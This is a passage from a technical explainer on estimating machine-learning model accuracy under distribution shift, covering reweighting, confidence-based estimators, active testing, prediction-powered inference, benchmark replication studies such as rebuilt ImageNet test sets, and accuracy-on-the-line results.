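so the effective sample should be about 19% of the actual one. The naval and power-plant datasets each had about 600 held-out cases for setting the intervals, which gives a prediction of about 116. The measured values were 130 and 172. The prediction is reasonably close, given that the real variables are not normal and that Lawal and colleagues measured the effective size with estimated weights.

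Because they had created the shift, they could also replace the estimated weights with exact ones. On the six datasets where this was possible, the method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage on the remaining cases was about the same. In this experiment, the obstacle was the loss of sample size, and better weights would not have helped. This is useful evidence for the theory because in most applications a developer cannot separate the effect of lost sample size from the effect of errors in the weights.

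A developer should not rely on effective sample size alone, because it does not detect when a whole region of the deployment data is missing from the held-out set. For concrete, it was higher under hard shift (60) than under soft shift (38), even though under hard shift none of the held-out cases was as old as the concrete in deployment. The abstention rule worked better because it also accounts for the new case's own weight. Even so, for concrete the method answered about eight cases per run, and its intervals contained the true value for only 67% of them.

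The label "hard" was also a poor predictor of how far the models' accuracy would fall. The typical prediction error grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant, 3.6 for concrete, 14 for the naval data and 70 for the yachts. The increase depends on how the predicted quantity behaves outside the training range. The resistance of a yacht's hull rises steeply at high speed, while a model based on decision trees predicts a constant beyond the last value in its training data.

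The air-quality data come from a sensor on an Italian street. The inputs gave little sign of the shift, since at most 1.6% of winter readings were outside the earlier range on any one input. But cold weather and ageing changed the relation between the sensor's signal and the true carbon monoxide concentration. In one run, the intervals of all four methods covered 93% to 97% of held-out readings from before December. The intervals of one of these methods, a standard statistical model called a Gaussian process, then covered 69% to 74% of the true values in each month from December to March.

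Held-out data also became a poor guide to choosing between models under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on data from the training source and compared the improvement on that data with the improvement later. The correlation was 0.33 with no shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift, where the tuned version beat the default settings only 49% of the time. They tested only one strength of soft shift, so they have too few levels of shift to plot a full curve of error against shift, and seven datasets are too few to rank the methods reliably.

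## Tests of methods that use data from deployment

Once a model is in use, its developer has a record of the inputs it receives. The correct labels may arrive late or never, but the developer can use the inputs to measure how the mix of cases has changed and how confident the model is about the new ones. Several methods estimate deployed accuracy from these measurements. Each has to assume something about the shift, because the same inputs can have different correct labels, as in the two hospitals with equal fever rates.

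### Weights on chosen slices

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, introduced the method of weighting on developer-defined slices. Mandoline has four steps:

1. The developer writes slicing functions, which are yes-or-no rules such as "the photograph is blurry" or "the text contains the word 'not'".
2. The developer applies these rules to the labelled test cases and the unlabelled deployment cases.
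3. Using half of the test cases, the software finds weights that make the slices as common as they are in deployment. Each weight is a product of one factor per slice and one factor for each pair of slices that the developer marks as related, so eight slices do not require 256 separate weights.
4. The weighted accuracy on the other half of the test cases is the estimate.

The test set must contain every combination of slices that occurs in deployment, and the model's accuracy within each combination must stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that the bias from changes within the slices stays below a limit that depends on the size of those changes.

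In the test most favourable to Mandoline, models classified faces as male or female, and the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% in the test data to 30% in deployment. One of the models was right on 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones. The unweighted test score was off by 1.74 points on average. Weights based on all the image features reduced this error to 0.53 points, and Mandoline reduced it to 0.16. But the researchers created the shift by changing the share of blurry photographs and gave Mandoline only the blur label as a slice, so its assumption held by design.

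A harder test used eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The data shifted from a single genre of text to many, and nobody had a list of what had changed, so Chen and colleagues built slices from each model's predictions and its uncertainty. Mandoline's average error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the plain test score and 5.5 to 6.4 for three methods that based their weights on all the features.

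The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of slices. In another language test, the estimates had an average error of 16.9 points with a single slice for overlapping words. The error fell to 5.9 points when Chen and colleagues added slices for other properties of the sentences and for the model's uncertainty, and to 0.6 when they added one based on ordinary importance weights. A developer without labels would have seen several very different estimates, with no way to tell that the last was the best.

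### Accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and a model's confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a model that is calibrated on the test data is usually no longer calibrated after a shift.

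Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in average confidence instead. If $\bar{c}_P$ and $\bar{c}_Q$ are the model's average confidence on the test and deployment cases, their difference of confidences gives the estimate

$$\hat{A}_{DoC} = \hat{A} - (\bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_Q).$$

If accuracy on the test set is 90% and average confidence falls from 94% on the test set to 88% in deployment, the estimated accuracy in deployment is 84%. This is correct if the model is also overconfident by four points in deployment.

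Guillory and colleagues tried this on 12 neural networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using six sets of images with natural shifts. Test accuracy overestimated accuracy on the shifted images by an average of 23 points. Average confidence was off by 9.2 points and the difference of confidences by 7.2. They then used artificially corrupted images with known labels to learn how much accuracy falls when confidence falls, which lowered the error to 5.0. Several standard measures of the distance between distributions worked well on new kinds of artificial corruption but did worse than average confidence on the natural shifts.

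Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues, counts the cases on which the model is confident enough:

1. Give each test case a score *s*, such as the model's confidence.
2. Find the threshold *t* for which the share of test cases scoring below *t* equals the model's error rate on the test set.
3. Estimate deployed accuracy as the share of deployment cases scoring *t* or more.

If the model is wrong on 10% of test cases, *t* is the score that cuts off the lowest 10%. If 18% of deployment cases fall below it, the estimate is 82%. The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the test set, it makes the number of wrong answers above the threshold equal the number of right answers below it. In deployment, with plenty of data, the error is

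$$\hat{A}_{ATC} - A_Q = \Pr\nolimits_Q[\text{wrong},\, s \ge t] - \Pr\nolimits_Q[\text{right},\, s < t].$$

The method therefore works as long as wrong predictions made with high confidence remain as common as correct predictions made with low confidence. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less closely tied to the label. In the same model, the method overestimates accuracy if the range of the informative feature narrows.

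The table gives some of their results, as average errors in percentage points of accuracy. They first adjusted all the models' confidences on the test data. The reweighting method is a form of Mandoline that uses only confidence levels as slices.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Reweighting by confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
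| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence had the lowest error in every row, and usually also beat a method based on how often two separately trained models agree. But even its error was between 11 and 18 points when the images showed kinds of animal or object missing from the training data. Methods that rely on the model's confidence can't be expected to work well on inputs that the model confidently misclassifies.

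### Newer versions

Models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident when they predict those classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single threshold can hide these opposite errors. MOVAL (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*) therefore sets a separate threshold, or a similar adjustment, for each predicted class, then averages the results of several methods.

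Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested MOVAL on 197 shifts in image classification. Its error in estimated accuracy averaged 3.09 points over three tasks, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Only seven of the shifts were real, and all seven came from photographs of skin lesions taken at other institutions. MOVAL's error on those seven was 3.9 points, compared with 8.3 for ordinary average thresholded confidence and 20.8 for unadjusted average confidence. These comparisons may overstate MOVAL's advantage, because its developers chose a different combination of methods for each task and metric.

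MOVAL can also estimate other measures of performance, but much less accurately. Its average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of a class's cases that the model finds) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right). Estimates with errors this large would be little help to a hospital that cares mainly about missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies.

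MOVAL's developers designed it for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They advise users to check that the population and the labelling rules have not changed, and say that it generally works best when each class is as common as before. The two-group example does not meet these conditions because its population changes. For more severe shifts, the developers recommend labelling a small sample of deployment data.

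Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, deal with population changes by combining confidence with importance weights. They estimate how much more likely each test case is in deployment than in the test set, and use the weighted cases to learn how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The average of these corrected confidences over the deployment cases is the estimated accuracy, and the estimate's error cannot exceed the remaining calibration error. They trained models on US census data from 2015, fitted their method on 2016 data and checked it on data from 2017 and 2018. Across 959 combinations of dataset and model, it beat the earlier methods they tried. The method still assumes covariate shift and depends on good weights.

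These methods have no settled ranking. Average confidence did badly in Garg and colleagues' experiments. But Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that it often beat more complex methods on binary classifiers under simulated covariate shift, and that the best method depended heavily on the case. Without labels from deployment, a developer cannot check which case applies.

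### Population changes and broken data

Reweighting assumes that a change in the recorded inputs reflects a change in the cases, but a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If customers listen less, more of them will leave. If the software fails to match customers to their listening records and enters zeros, the recorded activity also falls, but the customers are no more likely to leave than before.

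They simulated both problems and measured the error in the model's estimated F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulated fault, they set the activity of half the customers to zero. Optimal transport, the last method in the table, pairs each deployment case with a similar labelled test case and uses that case's label.

| What changed | Old test score | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
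|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records were missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one kind of change and did worse than the old test score for the other. When the records were missing, reweighting gave too much weight to test customers with no activity, who really had stopped listening and were likely to leave. When both changes occurred, the old test score had the lowest error, probably because the two effects partly cancelled out.

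Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce both changes on the labelled test data:

1. Use the pipeline's logs to find the fault and how often it occurs.
2. Damage the test data in the same way, for instance by blanking the same field equally often.
3. Reweight the test cases to match deployment, using only features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the damaged data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

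With missing values in the subscriber data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points for the old test score, 4.9 for reweighting and 3.0 for the combined method. Over twelve other datasets, the errors were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7 points. However, when values were missing from data on loan defaults, the old test score gave a better estimate of F1 than the combined method. The main experiments also covered only the best case, in which the developer has identified every fault.

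In a simulation of twelve weeks of deployment, the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The simulated faults did not cause this fall, which came as the share of customers leaving nearly doubled from the previous week. The developer would have learned about it 37 days later, when the labels arrived.

### Failures that the inputs do not reveal

A developer can detect some problems without labels, such as a combination of slices that appears in deployment but not in the test set, or a few test cases having most of the weight. MOVAL's developers treat strong disagreement between confidence scores as a sign of a severe shift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate radar detectors' performance after a shift, and that the overestimate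 is closely related to changes in the mix of predicted labels. A developer can monitor that mix without any true labels.

Other failures don't show up in the model's confidence. Suppose the model in the two-group example is as confident on the rare group as on everyone else. When that group grows from 2% to 40% of cases, the distribution of confidence stays the same. Difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence both still estimate the model's accuracy at 89.6%, although it has fallen to 82%. Mandoline would give 82% if the developer had thought to define the group as a slice. But like any reweighting method, it would miss a change in the model's accuracy within the group.

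The worst case in Guillory and colleagues' tests was a set of real photographs that other researchers had collected to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by 87 points on average. The best version of the difference of confidences was off by 38.9 points when they fitted it on artificial corruptions and by 29.3 points when they fitted it on natural shifts. Few deployments face data this hard, but the result is relevant to any system whose users look for inputs it gets wrong.

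### Eighty fresh labels

Labelling a random sample of deployment cases avoids all these assumptions. With *m* such cases, the variance of the average is $A_Q(1 - A_Q)/m$. In the two-group example, the reweighted estimate from 1,000 test cases has a variance of 1.83/1,000. The two are equally precise when

$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{m} = \frac{1.83}{1{,}000}, \qquad m = \frac{0.1476}{0.00183} \approx 81.$$

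Either way, the standard error is about 4.3 points. The fresh sample doesn't require weights, a list of groups or the assumption of covariate shift, so its estimate would still be right on average if the model's accuracy on the rare group had fallen to 50%. Its precision also doesn't depend on the test distribution, so 81 fresh labels would still have an effective sample size of 81 after the three-standard-deviation shift that reduced the effective size of the 10,000-case test set to about one.

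An estimate from 80 fresh labels is about as precise as the reweighted estimate, but both are imprecise. With 80 labels, the 95% interval extends about 8 points either side of the average, and narrowing it to 2 points either side takes about 1,400 labels. A developer who trusts the weights can average the fresh and reweighted estimates, which reduces the standard error to 3.0 points but relies again on the assumptions behind the weights.

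Comparing the two estimates is likely to reveal a wrong assumption only if it causes a large error. If accuracy on the rare group has fallen to 50%, the reweighted estimate is 8 points too high on average. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a 5% significance test would detect the problem only about a quarter of the time.

### Choosing which cases to label

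In active testing, the developer labels more of the cases that are likely to be informative and then corrects for having chosen them. Suppose there are *N* unlabelled deployment cases and each draw picks case *i* with probability $r_i$. After *m* draws, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N r_i}\,1[f(x_i) \ne y_i].$$

This is also importance weighting, but the developer sets the selection probabilities and so knows the weights exactly. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of selection.

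Suppose the model is unsure about a fifth of deployment cases and wrong on 70% of those, but wrong on only 5% of the rest. Its accuracy is again 82%. The developer draws half of the labels from the unsure cases, which then get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, while the others get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The variance per label is

$$0.5 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 1.6^2 \times 0.05 - 0.18^2 = 0.088,$$

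compared with 0.148 for random sampling. With 81 labels the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 4.3, and about 48 labels would match the precision of the 1,000 reweighted cases. Without the correction, the developer would report an accuracy of 62.5%, because the labelled sample contains far too many hard cases.

The choice relies on a guess about where the mistakes are, but a wrong guess does not bias the estimate. If the model is wrong equally often on both kinds of case, the standard error rises to 5.1 points, but the average estimate is still 82%. It is therefore safer to use confidence to choose which cases to label than to use it in place of labels.

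*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) applies a related idea to gradual shifts. The method matches each new batch of unlabelled cases to the previous one, forming a chain back to the original labelled data. It also measures the uncertainty of its estimate and picks cases to label to reduce it. In tests on synthetic and real gradual shifts, it improved on existing methods. Unlike the weighted estimate above, it depends on a good match between batches, and a sudden change would break the chain.

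### Many model-made labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to label all the deployment cases, and then uses a small human-labelled sample to correct that model's mistakes. For accuracy, the second model can act as a judge that marks each answer right (*J* = 1) or wrong (*J* = 0). If *h* is the human verdict on the same answer, the estimate is

$$\hat{A}_{PP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i - J_i).$$

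The formula is the same as for the doubly robust estimate, except that the human-labelled cases are a random sample from deployment and so all have a weight of 1. Its variance is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - J)}{m}.$$

With many machine-labelled cases the first term almost disappears. The second is small when the judge usually agrees with people.

Suppose the model is right on 82% of 10,000 deployment cases. The judge wrongly approves 6% of all the answers and wrongly rejects 2%, so its verdicts give an estimated accuracy of 86%. That estimate is four points too high, although its standard error is only about 0.35 points. Correcting it with human labels on 81 random cases removes this bias and gives a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. When combined with the judge's verdicts, about 43 human labels would be enough for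 a standard error of 4.3 points.

A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth adds noise. If it approved 86% of answers at random, the standard error would be 5.8 points, larger than with no judge. Developers can prevent this by multiplying the judge's verdicts in both sums by a coefficient, as with the earlier control variates, so that an uninformative judge has little influence. The human-labeled sample must also come from deployment, since a judge that is reliable on the test set may make different mistakes after the shift.

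### Late and missing labels

The main difficulty with these methods is getting labels. Expert time is expensive, and for some tasks labels aren't available right away at any price. Leest and colleagues point out that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and may not know that a borrower has defaulted until months after the loan. An estimate based on such late labels describes a past deployment distribution, and the distribution may have shifted again since then.

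The labels that arrive are often not a random sample. In the two-group example, suppose labels eventually arrive for 90% of ordinary cases but only 30% of cases from the rare group. The rare group then makes up 18% of the labelled cases instead of 40%, and the average accuracy on labelled cases is 86.4%, which is 4.4 points too high. Collecting more labels in the same way would not reduce this error. To correct it, the developer has to estimate each case's chance of having a label and weight the labelled cases by the inverse of that chance. The developer also has to assume that, among cases with the same estimated chance, whether a case gets a label is unrelated to whether the model got it wrong.

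Ulichney and Coston study this problem in intensive-care records, where a patient has a label only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test within 12 or 24 hours, depending on the outcome. They estimate a model's risk at three hospitals whose patients differ from those in the original data. In another experiment, they simulate labels so that older patients have a higher risk and are less likely to have a label. Correcting only for the difference between hospitals, or only for the missing labels, could misrepresent performance, and so could a simple combination of the two.

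Before launch, there are no deployment cases to label. To get some, a hospital can run the new model without showing clinicians its output, then label a random sample of the cases. This measures accuracy on that hospital's current patients, but another hospital would need its own sample.

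## Replication studies: old benchmarks rebuilt from scratch

Labelling fresh cases is also a way to check an old test score. Researchers have done this for public benchmarks whose test cases many teams had used for years to measure progress. They wanted a second sample from P, the original test distribution, rather than a sample from a deployment distribution. Even a second sample from P turned out to be hard to get.

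### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. For ImageNet they repeated the original procedure:

1. They searched the photo site Flickr for each class, as the original team had, and kept only images from about the same years.
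2. They showed the images in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers selected the images that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each grid, which also included some original test images.
3. They calculated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each class, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original images, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

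This gave 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the drop on the probit scale, calculated here from the published accuracies. This scale converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2).

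| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
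| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

### Overfitting or shift

Let P′ be the distribution that supplied the new images, and let *Â* and *Â*′ be a model's average scores on the old and new test sets. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

$$\hat{A} - \hat{A}' = (\hat{A} - A_P) + (A_P - A_{P'}) + (A_{P'} - \hat{A}').$$

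The first part is overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had spent years tuning their models on the same images, which could have raised the old scores without improving the models. The middle part is the effect of the shift from P to P′. The last part is sampling error, which is about one point at most with 10,000 images and so cannot explain an 11-point drop.

Comparing many models helps separate the effects of overfitting and shift, which can't be told apart from a single model's drop. The newest models had been tuned the most, so if overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most accuracy, and some older models should have overtaken them. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.11 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10.

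On CIFAR-10, drops of 2.9 and 12.5 points are both 0.45 standard deviations in the probit column. This suggests that the new images are harder by about the same amount for every model, and that the best models lose fewer points because they are closer to 100%. Recht and colleagues instead take the slopes above 1 to mean that better models are also more robust. The argument against overfitting holds under either interpretation, since a heavily overfitted model would have dropped further than the others in both points and standard deviations. It doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that inflates every model's old score equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

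They also showed how easily a small choice in building a test set can change the scores. From the same pool of Flickr images, they made two more versions of the ImageNet test set, with correct labels in all three:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
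| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The scores vary by 14 points, about as much as they do across all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that Recht and colleagues tested. The researchers concluded that distribution shift was the likely cause of the drop. But they had matched the new images' selection frequencies to those of the original images, so it was unclear what had shifted.

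### How noisy matching made the images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set to the way its images were matched to the originals. About ten workers judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was only a rough estimate of the share of all possible workers who would select it. These errors biased the matching even though they were as likely to be high as low.

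Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. To match the piles, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

The original ImageNet team had already filtered its images for quality, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool in which low selection frequencies were more common. If eight of ten workers select a new candidate, it is more likely to be a mediocre image that got lucky than a very clear one that got unlucky. Luck is a less likely explanation for an original image with the same eight votes. Matching the measured frequencies therefore pairs original images with new ones that are less recognisable on average.

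A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which has a higher average, among the original images. If *n* workers judge each candidate, the matched set follows the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{candidates}}(s).$$

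With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is in effect an unfiltered draw from the candidates. With 40 workers the share is 9%, and it would reach zero only with infinitely many workers. This model uses rejection sampling, as in the earlier theory, but the weights depend on a noisy measurement. A developer who reweights test cases by a badly measured feature, such as self-reported income, would undercorrect for the same reason.

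To check the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas in the first study the new images had seemed slightly ahead, by 73% to 71%. Both averages rose in the second study, probably because the researchers paid more and admitted only workers with good records, but workers could not tell the old images from the new ones.

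The bias also appears in the first study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues matched images using five workers' votes each instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14. When they matched on half of the workers' votes and checked the result on the other half, the first half overstated the new images' selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

They then estimated what the drop would have been with correct matching, in three ways:

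- **Reweighting.** They took the models' accuracy on new images at each measured frequency and averaged it using the original images' frequencies. With 40 votes per image, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because 40 votes are still a noisy measurement.
- **The jackknife.** This standard technique recalculates an estimate with one observation left out at a time, here one worker's vote, and uses the change to predict the result with unlimited observations. It reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
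- **A model of the true frequencies.** They fitted smooth curves to the distribution of true frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each one, allowing for the noise in the votes. This left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01, so there was no longer clear evidence that more accurate models lose fewer points.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other distribution shifts, or bias that the correction missed. The correction ignores the fact that some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show. The original images had also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones had passed only one.

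The 11.7-point drop is still real for a user, because the models did get that many more of the new images wrong. But about 8 of those points are now explained by a shift that the replicators had tried to prevent. They had the original instructions, the same source of photographs and a good measure of difficulty, and they still sampled from a different distribution. A developer comparing a test set with deployment usually has less information. A check that uses the same noisy measurements as the matching will tend to miss a shift, as the first comparison of selection frequencies did.

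### Accuracy on the line

If a shift lowers every model's score but keeps the order, a developer can still use the old test set to choose between models. Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which this happens. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If difficulty is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then averaging over the images gives

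$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right).$$

The probit transformation is the inverse of Φ, so accuracy on the probit scale is a linear function of skill. Plotting the models' probit-scale accuracies on one test set against those on another therefore gives a straight line, even if the two sets have different μ and σ, and the models rank in the same order on both.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They measured the fit with *R*², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. *R*² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 0.995 for CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

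A high *R*² over a wide range of accuracies is less informative about models with similar accuracy. With an *R*² of 0.996, the typical deviation from the line is √0.004, or about 6%, of the standard deviation of the models' accuracies. If that standard deviation is ten points, the typical deviation is roughly 0.6 points. The old test set can then reliably separate a model at 70% from one at 80%, but not two models half a point apart. For example, the model that ranked fourth on the original ImageNet test set, 0.4 points behind the leader, ranked first on the rebuilt one.

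Under some shifts, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data did not follow a line. In Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave a linear fit with an *R*² of only 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as Miller and colleagues' theory had predicted.

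Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the line relating held-out scores to scores under distribution shift. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet fell on one line, and models trained only on those photographs fell on another. When two models fall on different lines, the one with the higher held-out score can do worse under shift.

### Checking the line without labels

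A developer needs labels from Q to see whether accuracy lies on a line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a substitute that needs only unlabelled cases. Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, right or wrong. The researchers found that when neural networks' accuracies under P and Q lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. When the accuracies do not, neither do the agreement rates. The method has four steps:

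1. Collect several neural networks and measure each one's accuracy on the labelled test set.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on the test cases and on the unlabelled deployment cases.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*. If the points lie far from the line, do not trust the next step.
4. Apply the same line to accuracy:

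$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat{A}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{A}) + b.$$

For the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the line estimated from model agreement had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. PNASNet's accuracy of 82.9% on the original test set is 0.950 on the probit scale, so its estimated accuracy on the rebuilt set is 0.972 × 0.950 − 0.274 = 0.650 on the same scale, or 74.2%. Its measured accuracy was 72.2%.

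A refined version, which also uses each model's own agreement rates, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight shifts where agreement lay on a line. On the other two, the hospital images and the wildlife photographs, its errors were 5.5 and 4.9 points, compared with about 12 points on both for average thresholded confidence. The developer does not need to train many separate models, because saved copies from different stages of one training run gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

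The warning in the third step is an advantage over confidence-based methods, but it depends on an empirical pattern. The matching lines did not appear for random forests and other classical methods. Agreement rates also cannot distinguish between the two hospitals with equal fever rates, because the inputs are the same in both.

### Models with equal test scores

Developers often choose between models with nearly the same test accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

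Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training data. On ImageNet, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so changing only the seed could shift accuracy by several points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test barely predicted its rank on the altered images. The seed had much less effect on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

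The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. There were fewer of these images (287 against 3,712), but a significance test suggested that this did not explain the difference. The evidence that copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed by patients' skin type was weaker, with one *p*-value of 0.03 among the four skin types tested.

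These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose test accuracies were tens of points apart, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies within a fraction of a point of each other. The standard test set can show that a modern network is better than AlexNet in both settings, but it may not help a developer choose between two copies of that network. That choice requires test cases that resemble deployment.

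### When the better test score belongs to the worse model

A shift can also reverse the ranking. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks on the hospital images, using ten random seeds for each network and between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes gave slightly higher accuracy at the original hospitals but lower accuracy at the new one, so a developer who stopped at the best test score would have trained too long for the new hospital.

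Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this reversal because of the models they compared. When the researchers kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared, leaving models with similar test scores and widely varying accuracy at the new hospital. They found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets. In the hospital data, though, ordinary models differed little in test accuracy, and the pattern became obvious only with a training method that deliberately produces unusual models.

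In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify wrong labels in the training data as one cause. To fit a wrongly labelled case exactly, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the right answer. These may do little harm on data like the training data, but they cause errors when a shift changes them. The researchers prove that, for linear classifiers under certain conditions, the probability of an error after the shift rises towards 1 as the model relies on more of these features.

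They trained more than 400 networks to test this on satellite images selected so that the type of object correlated with the region.

| Training labels | Did the model fit every training label? | Relation between original and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
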